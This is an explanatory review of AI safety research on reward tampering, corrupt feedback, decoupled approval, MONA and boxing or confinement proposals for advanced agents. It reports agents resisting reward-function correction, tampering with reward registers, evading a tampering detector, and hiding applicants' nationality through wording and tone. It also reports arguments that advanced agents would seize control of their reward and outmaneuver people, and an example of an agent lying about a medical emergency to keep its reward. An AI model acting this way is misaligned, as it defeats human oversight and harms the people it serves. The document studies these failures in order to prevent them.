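But the agent chooses its next action with whatever reward function it has by then, so it may work against its earlier plans. It could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then have to push them out again. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways to handle this.

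The first agent takes such changes into account when it plans. It initially values rocks and predicts that after meeting the user it would collect diamonds instead. Its current reward function scores that outcome badly, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It never tampers to get easy reward, but it resists correction. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason.

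The other agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions, so it has no incentive to avoid the user or step on the memory tiles. It sets off to collect rocks and passes the user, who corrects the function. It then collects the diamond. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same approach in 2016 to design agents that do not resist interruption.

| Agent | What it collects | Reward received | Reward by the intended function |
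|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Two rocks and the diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, plans for changes | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-reward, ignores changes | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function does what the designer wants and receives the least reward. It is not the better choice in every setting, because it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. The agent that plans for changes protects its reward function from both accidents and corrections.

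Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to learn the intended reward function, including one that treats the user's feedback as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid, this agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect, and it has no reason to falsify evidence that it needs. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that values information might also get it in unacceptable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

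### Three assumptions behind the result

The diagrams for current-reward agents support these conclusions only because certain arrows are missing. Everitt and colleagues state the missing arrows as three assumptions.

- The reward function is *private*, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is *uninformative*, which means that it reveals nothing about how the world will change.
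- It is *state-based*, which means that it pays for the state of the world and not for the current settings of the reward function itself.

If all three conditions hold, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have only one reason to influence the function, which is to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence the function, and this second result requires only that the function be private and state-based.

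These assumptions are a modeled interface. A security proof lists what the attacker can see and do, and a diagram shows what can affect what. Neither covers a channel it leaves out. For example, a diagram of Layzell's experiment drawn beforehand would probably have had no arrow from the PCs to the circuit.

Everitt and colleagues say that the assumptions would be easy to miss without careful modeling and may not fully hold in many situations. In their first example, the reward function is not private because other agents can read it, and an agent may rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. In their second, the function is informative because the user's reaction to a change may reveal something useful, so an agent that plans ahead might alter the function just to see what the user does. The state-based assumption would fail if, for instance, the function gave extra reward for having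 generous settings.

A real agent's reward function is stored in a physical computer's memory, where other programs may read it and engineers may notice that it has changed. Whether it is private therefore depends on the machine and the people around it. An engineer has to check this separately, just as they have to check the noise level of a masked chip.

The analysis also assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that the agent has well-defined channels for its actions and observations. It does not address whether the intended reward function is good. It improves on an informal argument because a designer can check each assumption for a particular system.

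### Fake diamonds on the lens

Current-reward optimization does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. A standard agent covers the view with four fake diamonds, walks to the goal area and receives the maximum reward without moving a real diamond. This leaves the reward function unchanged, so an agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function has the same incentive to tamper.

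One solution is to make the reward function depend on the whole history of actions and observations. It can then give reward only if the agent has taken exactly the right steps, which in this grid are moving one step up and one to the right, and then stopping. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who already knew the right steps could program them directly.

Bill Hibbard proposed a more useful solution in 2012, which was to base the reward on what the agent believes instead of what the camera shows. The agent needs a model of the world that predicts what it will see later. In this grid, the fake pictures come off if the agent tries to add a fifth, so a model that predicts well has to track where the real diamonds are. Putting a picture on the lens changes the observation but not the agent's belief about the diamonds, so the agent gets no reward for it.

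The agent's model then becomes another possible target. Suppose one model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model lists the same two numbers in the opposite order. A reward function written for the old order would reward the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues deal with this as they did with the reward function, by having the agent plan as if its present model would stay in use. The agent then has no incentive to change the model, provided the model is also private.

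The reward function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the agent is making progress. If the camera's images never depend on the real diamonds, the model need not represent them.

Everitt and colleagues considered the more obvious defense of isolating or encrypting the reward process, but doubted it would keep working, since more capable agents might find a way around most barriers. Their approach leaves the agent able to tamper with its reward but removes its reason to do so, which cryptographers cannot do because they don't design the attacker.

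### Would an advanced agent seize its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would probably tamper with their reward unless their designers took special care. Their paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, starts with a favorable case in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The goal is well specified because the box is always right.

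The agent's experience fits at least two hypotheses. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two numbers were the same in all its past data. The argument has six premises, most of which Cohen discusses in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
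2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. With enough possible actions, it can probably find some way to control its reward permanently.
6. It can outmaneuver less capable people who try to stop it.

For the fourth premise, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, because the computer passes on whatever the camera records. The experiment would therefore always refute the hypothesis that the designers wanted the agent to believe.

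The agent then does best by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from interfering. Cohen expects that even if the agent is already almost certain of receiving the maximum reward for a million years, it will use more energy and materials, including some that people need to grow food, to become slightly more certain. For example, it could build defenses against comets.

Cohen accepts that the premises can fail. For a program that only plays chess, the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games, so the third premise is false. He expects the premise to hold for agents that do varied work in the real world, because they already need detailed knowledge of cameras and computers. He has also designed an agent that violates the second premise, and he thinks agents that plan only for the near future might be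 safe.

Training the agent with some deliberately false readings might not solve the problem. If the designers held up the paper themselves and pressed a button to tell the agent that the reading didn't count, the agent could conclude that its reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated and fits the data equally well. Cohen thinks enough such complications might eventually make the agent disregard the camera hypothesis, and would like researchers to investigate this.

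*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for cheating. Cohen doubts that AI overseers would help against a much more advanced agent. If the overseers also work for reward, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

The argument so far assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce such an agent. In the systems he had in mind, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations in the agent led to the rewarded action, and those computations may have had nothing to do with reward.

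Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button exists. It could seize the button, but its training has made it care about trash. It can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a machine that presses buttons instead of picking up trash, so it leaves the button alone.

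He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

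Turner agrees that AIXI, the idealized agent behind the software demonstration, would tamper with its reward. But AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and he knows of no evidence that trained systems become more like it as they improve.

Cohen replies that in many tasks an agent has to work out its goal while doing them. Suppose it plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few attempts at each game to learn what raises the score, then do that in the rest. Whatever its deeper motives, it is treating an observation as evidence of what it should achieve, and it can interfere with that observation. He finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward in general without trying to get it.

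Cohen responds to the comparison with evolution by pointing out that evolution is slow and that humans are still evolving. He expects better training algorithms to be much faster at eliminating agents that pass up reward. He also thinks part of the dispute is about wording. Turner would say that a chess program simply wants to win, while Cohen would say that it is certain its reward comes from winning. Cohen prefers his wording because it raises the question of why the program is so certain, and whether it would remain certain in a less restricted setting.

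If reward always accompanies the intended task during training, an agent that pursues reward behaves the same as one that pursues the task, so training cannot favor either. If a mistaken judgment or an unprotected score sometimes makes reward differ from success at the task, training favors the agent that pursues reward. Cohen's video games require the agent to pay attention to the score, whereas Turner's robot can do its whole job without taking the button into account.

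Turner's objection is compatible with the results of Everitt and colleagues, who analyzed agents that optimize a given objective and left open whether training produces such agents. It also allows for tampering by an agent with no interest in reward. Turner concedes that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it does. Layzell's search similarly kept the circuits that picked up radio signals because they scored well, without any circuit having to represent the score or try to raise it.

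In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without giving it a model of the world for planning. The original essay left open what happens when the agent starts out as a language model. Turner has since accepted that such a model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

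## 2020: Experiments with feedback the agent can corrupt

Experiments can partly answer whether training produces agents that tamper with their reward. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind trained neural networks in a simulated world where tampering was possible, and found that the networks learned to tamper under a standard learning method.

In most simulators, a program computes the reward and passes it directly to the learning algorithm, so nothing the agent does in the simulated world can change the number on the way. *REALab* (2020) questions this secure feedback assumption, under which the agent always receives the true feedback and cannot corrupt it. The assumption may fail for an embedded agent, which can affect the people or programs that judge it.

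### Reward stored in blocks

The paper's platform, REALab, puts the feedback inside the simulated world. A program still computes the feedback, but then writes it to a register made of two blocks, and the learning algorithm reads it from the distance between them. An agent that pushes or throws a block therefore changes its own feedback. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading.

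In a LessWrong forum post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues objected to the common remark that a tampering agent has maximized the reward function it was given. In REALab, the given reward function is the program that writes to the register. An agent that throws the blocks around may score very badly by that function while the register holds a huge number.

The platform works like a unit test in software, although a real system is unlikely to keep its reward in blocks. A design that learns to move the blocks has a flaw that could matter in other settings. Passing the test does not rule out tampering with something else.

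### True and observed feedback

The corrupt-reward model of 2017 had a true reward and a reading that might be wrong. The corrupt feedback Markov decision process adds questions. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action, and submits a query k. The user's true feedback is δ(s, k). Meanwhile the action has moved the world to a new state s', and the agent receives

observed feedback = c(s', k, δ(s, k)),

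where c is the corruption function. If nothing has disturbed the feedback, c returns δ(s, k) unchanged.

Suppose the agent can collect an apple, which the user scores as 1, or push a block, which the user scores as 0. Pushing the block also adds 10 to the next reading.

| Action taken | Action asked about | True feedback | Corruption | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Collect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
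| Collect | Push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push | Collect | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Push | Push | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An ordinary agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push.

The corruption function in this model covers only the difference between the user's true feedback and what the agent observes. The true feedback can itself be mistaken, and an agent that exploits a user's mistaken score is gaming the feedback without corrupting it.

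### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for learning from feedback the agent can corrupt. The method uses approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because approval already reflects those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now, which researchers call myopic optimization.

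Approval alone doesn't stop tampering, since the agent can still corrupt the score for the action it takes. The agent could instead describe each action to the supervisor and wait for a score before acting, so that the action couldn't affect its own score. But a person would have to approve every step in real time. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait.

1. The agent draws an action to take from its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action.
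2. It independently draws an action to ask about from the same policy. The two may happen to be the same.
3. The agent carries out the action it drew to take, and the supervisor scores the action it asked about.
4. The agent reads the score, which its behavior may have corrupted.
5. The learning algorithm uses the score to make the action in the question more or less likely. It does not use the score to judge the action taken.

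If the agent in the example pushes half the time, all four rows of the table are equally likely. The average score is 6 for a question about collecting and 5 for a question about pushing. Corruption raises both averages by 5, so the average for collecting is still 1 higher, as in the true feedback. If the agent pushed 90 percent of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9.

### Why the offset cancels

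The proof is shortest for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the policy's parameters θ after each score:

change in θ = α × observed score × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s, the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A high score for k therefore makes k more likely.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is additive and does not depend on the query. In other words, it adds some number c, which depends on the new state s' but not on the question. Leaving out α, the expected update is then

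E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two separate averages because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The second average is always zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel when averaged over the policy. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves only the update from uncorrupted approval.

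In the example, let θ be a single number that makes collecting more likely as it rises. When both actions have a probability of one half, the gradient is +½ for a question about collecting and −½ for a question about pushing. The four rows of the table give updates of 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5, which average 0.25. Without corruption, the updates would be 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, which also average 0.25. An ordinary agent sees only the first and last rows, so its average update is −2.25 and it learns to push.

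The cancellation holds only on average. Single updates of 5.5 and −5 are much larger than 0.25, so corruption still makes learning noisier.

Blinding protects RSA in a similar way. The signer's running time still varies, but the variation is no longer correlated with anything the attacker can predict, just as a decoupled agent can still corrupt its scores but not in a way that correlates with the action being judged.

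### A correlation that survived

Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They tested it on a two-action problem with the same scores and the same offset of 10. The simplest version learned to tamper, even though it drew its question independently at every step.

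This happened because the policy changed during training. When the estimates favored pushing, the agent mostly pushed and mostly asked about pushing, so pushing received most of the inflated scores. When the estimates favored collecting, the agent mostly asked about collecting and received accurate, low scores. Pushing therefore kept the higher estimate.

The solution was to make larger updates for actions the agent rarely asks about. With this correction, the estimates favored collecting more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 percent of runs without it and none with ordinary approval.

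A causal influence diagram would not reveal this failure. The question has no causal effect on the corruption, so the diagram would show no incentive to tamper through it. These diagrams describe an agent that already optimizes a given objective, but here the learning algorithm favored something else. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyzed the algorithms themselves.

The experiments also included 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the true rewards. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval earned at least 80 percent of the approver's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35 percent.

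### The Unlock Door experiment

The main experiment used REALab. In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves around a large room with a first-person view and collects small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The approval came from a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the same task with secure rewards. The network did not penalize tampering, because a human supervisor might not recognize it either. Most agents trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps.

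The researchers counted a whole episode as tampering if the number written to the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the agent read. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds and 5,000 evaluation episodes. The return is the true value of the apples collected, whatever the register showed.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
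| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered no more often.

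Much of the improvement over standard learning came from learning from ordinary approval, without decoupling. An agent trained this way does not plan ahead for reward, so it has no reason to seek out the blocks. But it still tampered when it came across a register while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced this kind of tampering by more than half in both versions.

The approval agents had only two training runs, but their tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the effect of decoupling is probably real. The rates for standard agents varied by 20 points across three runs. Returns could differ by almost 1 between runs, so the gap between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

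The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It reduced the agent's reward when it detected signs of tampering, and ended the episode if its estimated probability of tampering was above one half. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to tamper in ways it did not detect. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupled approval, so that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses. A developer can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished agent.

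### Corruption that depends on the question

Uesato and colleagues considered their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can raise the score for questions about that same action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful.

Suppose pushing the block adds 10 to the score only when the question is about pushing. If the agent pushes half the time, the average score is 1 for collecting and 5 for pushing, so under decoupled approval it learns to push. If it pushes only 5 percent of the time, the average for pushing is 0.5, and it learns to collect. In this example, the method works if the agent starts out pushing less than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a weaker guarantee of this kind might hold more generally, but did not prove one.

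Corruption can also erase the score instead of adding to it. If pushing sets the reading to 10 whatever the true score, collecting still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks as the agent pushes more. If every reading is 10, the agent can't learn anything from them.

When corruption has no limit, as in the example of the two rooms, an agent needs another source of information. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether language models make good use of one. In a game with two buttons, the reported results may flip because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has begun to lie. One independently verified result shows which happened. Given such a result, a language model with 72 billion parameters always recognized a lying scorekeeper, but called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time even when nothing had changed. The models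 tested were fairly old and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

### An approver who has to foresee the consequences

Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor who can judge long-term consequences well. In Unlock Door, that judgment came from a network trained on the true rewards, which a designer would not normally have. A human supervisor would have to score actions the agent never took and imagine their consequences. People could not answer anywhere near 100 million questions, though Uesato and colleagues hoped other learning methods would need far fewer.

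In the second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the amount of tampering depended heavily on the approver. An approver that was blind to tampering often tampered when it did the task itself, and so did agents trained on its approval. With an approver trained to avoid tampering, every approval agent tampered in at most 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgment from corruption but does not improve it. One reader of the LessWrong post was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is.

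Approval has since become part of the debate about how to train language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls decoupling "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", in which a supervisor judges each step instead of the final result. An assistant that gradually makes its user easier to please gains nothing under such feedback, because the user's later satisfaction does not change the score for an earlier action. The paper adds that penalizing tampering works only when people can detect it.

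Its experiments used math problems and did not test tampering. A model trained to imitate worked solutions gave wrong answers 22.3 percent of the time, and one rewarded only for final answers did so 23.5 percent of the time. But among correct answers, the reasoning was wrong in 11.4 percent of cases for the first model and 19.8 percent for the second.

### Accidents

An agent with no reason to corrupt its feedback may still do so by accident. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat decoupled approval as one case of a general method that trains an agent to ignore any benefit from influencing certain parts of the world. They point out that removing the incentive is enough only if those parts are also unlikely to suffer harmful side effects, an assumption that earlier work had not acknowledged.

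They compare this with computer security. Making a user type out a command before deleting a project prevents accidents but not sabotage, whereas a secret password prevents both. Their method suits systems that resist accidents but not sabotage. REALab's blocks resisted accidents fairly well, since the agent with secure reward disturbed them in only 6 percent of episodes.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

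In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also combine short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval, but without a separate question. They describe decoupled approval as similar but dependent on stronger assumptions. They target multi-step reward hacking, where an early action prepares for a later one.

In one test, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in, earning the reward twice. The MONA agent pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone, because blocking it leads to reward only later.

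MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but by the paper's theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. If a single action can corrupt the score, MONA has the same weakness as the ordinary approval agents in Unlock Door, and decoupling could help.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that the source of the approval matters too. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording, and MONA did not. But the behavior returned under MONA when the approval was based on how well a separate, frozen model decided from the rewritten text. The frozen model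 responded to the text's tone, so the first model learned to convey nationality through tone.

Farquhar and colleagues call this way of producing approval conceptually related to decoupled approval. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on how it turns out. Decoupled approval conflicts with this conclusion only if the supervisor scores actions by trying them out, which the 2020 method neither requires nor forbids.

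When an overseer judges plans in advance, the agent cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. For example, an overseer would probably have rejected a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

The approver is also hard to replace with a learned one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original data from the camera task, ordinary learning led to hacking in 91.5 percent of episodes. With a perfect approver, there was no hacking and the agent did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then trained simple approvers from examples. In the best result, there was again no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained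 for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it failed at so much that it had little chance to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned approver is safe.

### Making the feedback secure again

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) instead tries to make the secure feedback assumption true for language-model agents. For every part of a task, including how the agent did the work, it requires evidence the agent cannot write. A verifier with no network connection checks the signed record and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent met every requirement. This avoids the need for an approver who can foresee consequences, but it works only if the agent cannot alter the evidence before it is signed, or sign false evidence itself.

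## 2010–2026: Whether proofs about AI can cover the physical machine

An agent can't forge evidence it can't reach. Since at least 2010, people working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) have debated whether anyone can prove that a program on a real computer is confined in this way. Skeptics often cite side channels.

### Running a program while it stays encrypted

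In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) imagined an untrusted program that may be far more intelligent than people. Its owner wants something useful from it, such as the design of a safer AI. Blocking the program's messages is not enough, because every running computer gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano thought it hard to know what such a program could do with them.

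He proposed running the program under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had published the first such scheme in 2009. Plain RSA already allows one operation, multiplication. With the toy values N = 33 and e = 3, 2 encrypts to 8 and 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which is 17 modulo 33, and 17 is the encryption of 2 × 4 = 8. Gentry's scheme allows any calculation, including running a whole program, since a program is data that another program can process.

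1. The owner encrypts the untrusted program and its data with a public key, and runs it for a fixed time.
2. The owner deletes the program and keeps its encrypted answer.
3. A checking program, which also works on encrypted data, tests the answer. The owner decrypts only the result of the test, which is a single bit.
4. If the answer passed, the owner decrypts it.

The security argument is a reduction. If someone could tell by watching the computer whether it was running the untrusted program or a harmless one of the same length, they could break the encryption by running an encrypted program and watching the computer. Running it requires only the public key, and watching can include measuring heat or radio waves, so the proof covers the side channels of the computer that runs the program. The full-domain-hash proof could not cover a signer's side channels, because the signing device holds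 a secret that its emissions may reveal.

Some other computer has to hold the secret key. Christiano warned that calculations with the key give off radiation, and that a powerful enough program might recover the key from sufficiently detailed sensor readings in its data. He suggested using a quantum computer for that step, or destroying the original key and keeping a restricted one that could decrypt only an approved answer. He still told a commenter that the design protected against "almost all side channel attacks".

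Years later, after the discovery of Spectre, another commenter objected that the program could send messages through timing, by alternating pauses with long and short calculations like Morse code, much as Lampson's program did in 1973. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause. The computer can't read the program's data, so it must carry out the same steps whatever the program is doing. When the program chooses between two results, for example, the computer calculates both, as constant-time code does.

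Christiano guessed in 2010 that this protection would make a program run a couple of billion times slower, even with special hardware, though he would not have been surprised if researchers eventually reduced the slowdown to a factor of 100.

He thought the weak point was the test of the answer, not the encryption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on alignment, thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. The box is better suited to a question whose answer a simple program can check. It is of little use for an agent that operates a robot or manages a company's accounts, because somebody has to decrypt every action the agent outputs. Christiano later wrote that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

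### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a physical box with an attempt to remove the agent's reason to leave it. The agent runs on a computer built into the wall of a sealed room and shows text on a screen to a human operator, who enters replies and rewards. It tries to maximize reward only for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. Anything it caused outside would therefore come too late to raise its reward.

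Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Two hypotheses may fit the agent's experience equally well, as with the box and the camera in Cohen's later paper. The agent's reward may be the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram does not guarantee a well-behaved agent, because the agent plans with its own model of the world, which may contain arrows that the designer's diagram does not.

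The proposed solution is to penalize hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict rewards during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, so it should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

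The theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the agent plans with a hypothesis that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. It gives no guarantee about earlier episodes, and it depends on several assumptions.

- The agent's hypotheses include a true description of the world. This makes the agent far too slow to build.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.
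- The computer runs the algorithm correctly. In the paper's words, "we also assume the computer running the algorithm has not been tampered with".
- What happens in the room can't affect the outside world until the episode is over.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of the second assumption in ten simple control tasks and found that successful programs tended to use more memory on the larger tasks. They did not claim that this was conclusive. A fault attack violates the third assumption.

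For the fourth, Cohen and colleagues designed a room where the operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box, and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. They thought a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

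To argue that this room is sealed, Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only through vibrations in matter, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves, and they address each in turn. Vibrations are the hardest to stop, because something solid has to hold the room up. They propose damping the vibrations and masking what remains with random noise, which limits the leak to some small number of bits. They also consider neutrinos, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. In 1973, Lampson doubted that this method of listing every channel and blocking each one would work for a complex computer system. It is more plausible here because the list comes from physics and because only a person is inside the glass.

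The room does not protect the operator from the agent. Cohen offered small cash prizes for criticism of the result in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and the computer engineer Wei Dai won several. Dai asked whether an agent that Cohen had called "benign" would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen later replaced "benign" in the title with "unambitious", because that was what he had formally shown.

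Dai also imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer were yes, the agent would say no, because an operator who left for the hospital would end the episode and the agent's reward. Cohen agreed that the agent would do only tasks an operator can judge without leaving the room. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the theorem addresses one route to reward tampering but does not stop the agent from gaming the operator's judgment.

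### Should cryptography's record make alignment researchers pessimistic?

In 2021 Christiano described doing alignment research by proposing a training method, looking for a plausible story about how it could fail, and then revising the method. He compared this to the early days of modern cryptography. Dai, who knew the record of provable security well and had pointed out a weakness in SSH's encryption in 2002, asked why the comparison did not make Christiano "a lot more pessimistic", as it had made Dai himself. He also asked what Christiano would do if proofs of alignment turned out to be infeasible, or if nobody could be very confident in their definitions and assumptions.

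Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks that a security proof leaves out, and that systems stay vulnerable mainly because people don't give security much priority. He expected that even an outsider with a theoretical background, like himself, could find such attacks on almost any system that was supposed to be provably secure. He suggested testing this by comparing a published proof for SSH with a modern implementation. He guessed that any important weakness was already known, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

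SSH's history partly supports each of them. The length field missing from the 2002 proof was easy to see, but researchers didn't publish an attack that used it until seven years later. The assumption behind the Terrapin attack, announced two years after this exchange, was harder to find. Both cases suggest that an omission can be easy to name in hindsight even if no one knew beforehand that it mattered.

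Christiano also doubted the analogy. A cryptographer has to defend against attackers who already exist, but he thought alignment was more about not creating an adversary in the first place, and he was unsure whether the two problems behaved the same way. He also wanted more than proofs before using a training method whose failure would be catastrophic. He planned to combine proofs of whatever properties could be proved with tests on hostile inputs and experiments under the worst training conditions the safety argument allowed.

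### Leaking out and leaking in

In 2022 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argued that the usual warning about side channels combines two problems. Information can leak out of a computation, as in Kocher's attacks, or leak in, so that a program learns something about the world that nobody included in its data.

Dalrymple accepted that it is very hard to stop information leaking out of a computer, because an attacker outside can use any physical instrument. A program has no instruments of its own. If the computer correctly calculates a deterministic function, whose output depends only on its input, the result can't depend on the room temperature or the time of day, so the program has no way to detect them.

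He concluded that developers could keep a specialized AI ignorant of, say, virology or human psychology under two conditions. They would have to train it only on data with no clues to those subjects, such as games of Go that it plays against itself, and run it deterministically, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness. He did not think that either condition was met by default. Today's language models fail the first because they learn about people and computers from large collections of web text, so the proposal does not apply to them.

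One objection was that a program could learn about the machine it runs on from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A large sum may therefore come out differently when it is divided among eight processors than when one processor does it all. Determinism doesn't prevent this, because a result that is the same every time can still depend on the machine's design. Dalrymple thought that such details revealed little, since any civilization's computers would probably use similar arithmetic. The commenter replied that many small design choices add up, and that nobody knows how many clues a program would need.

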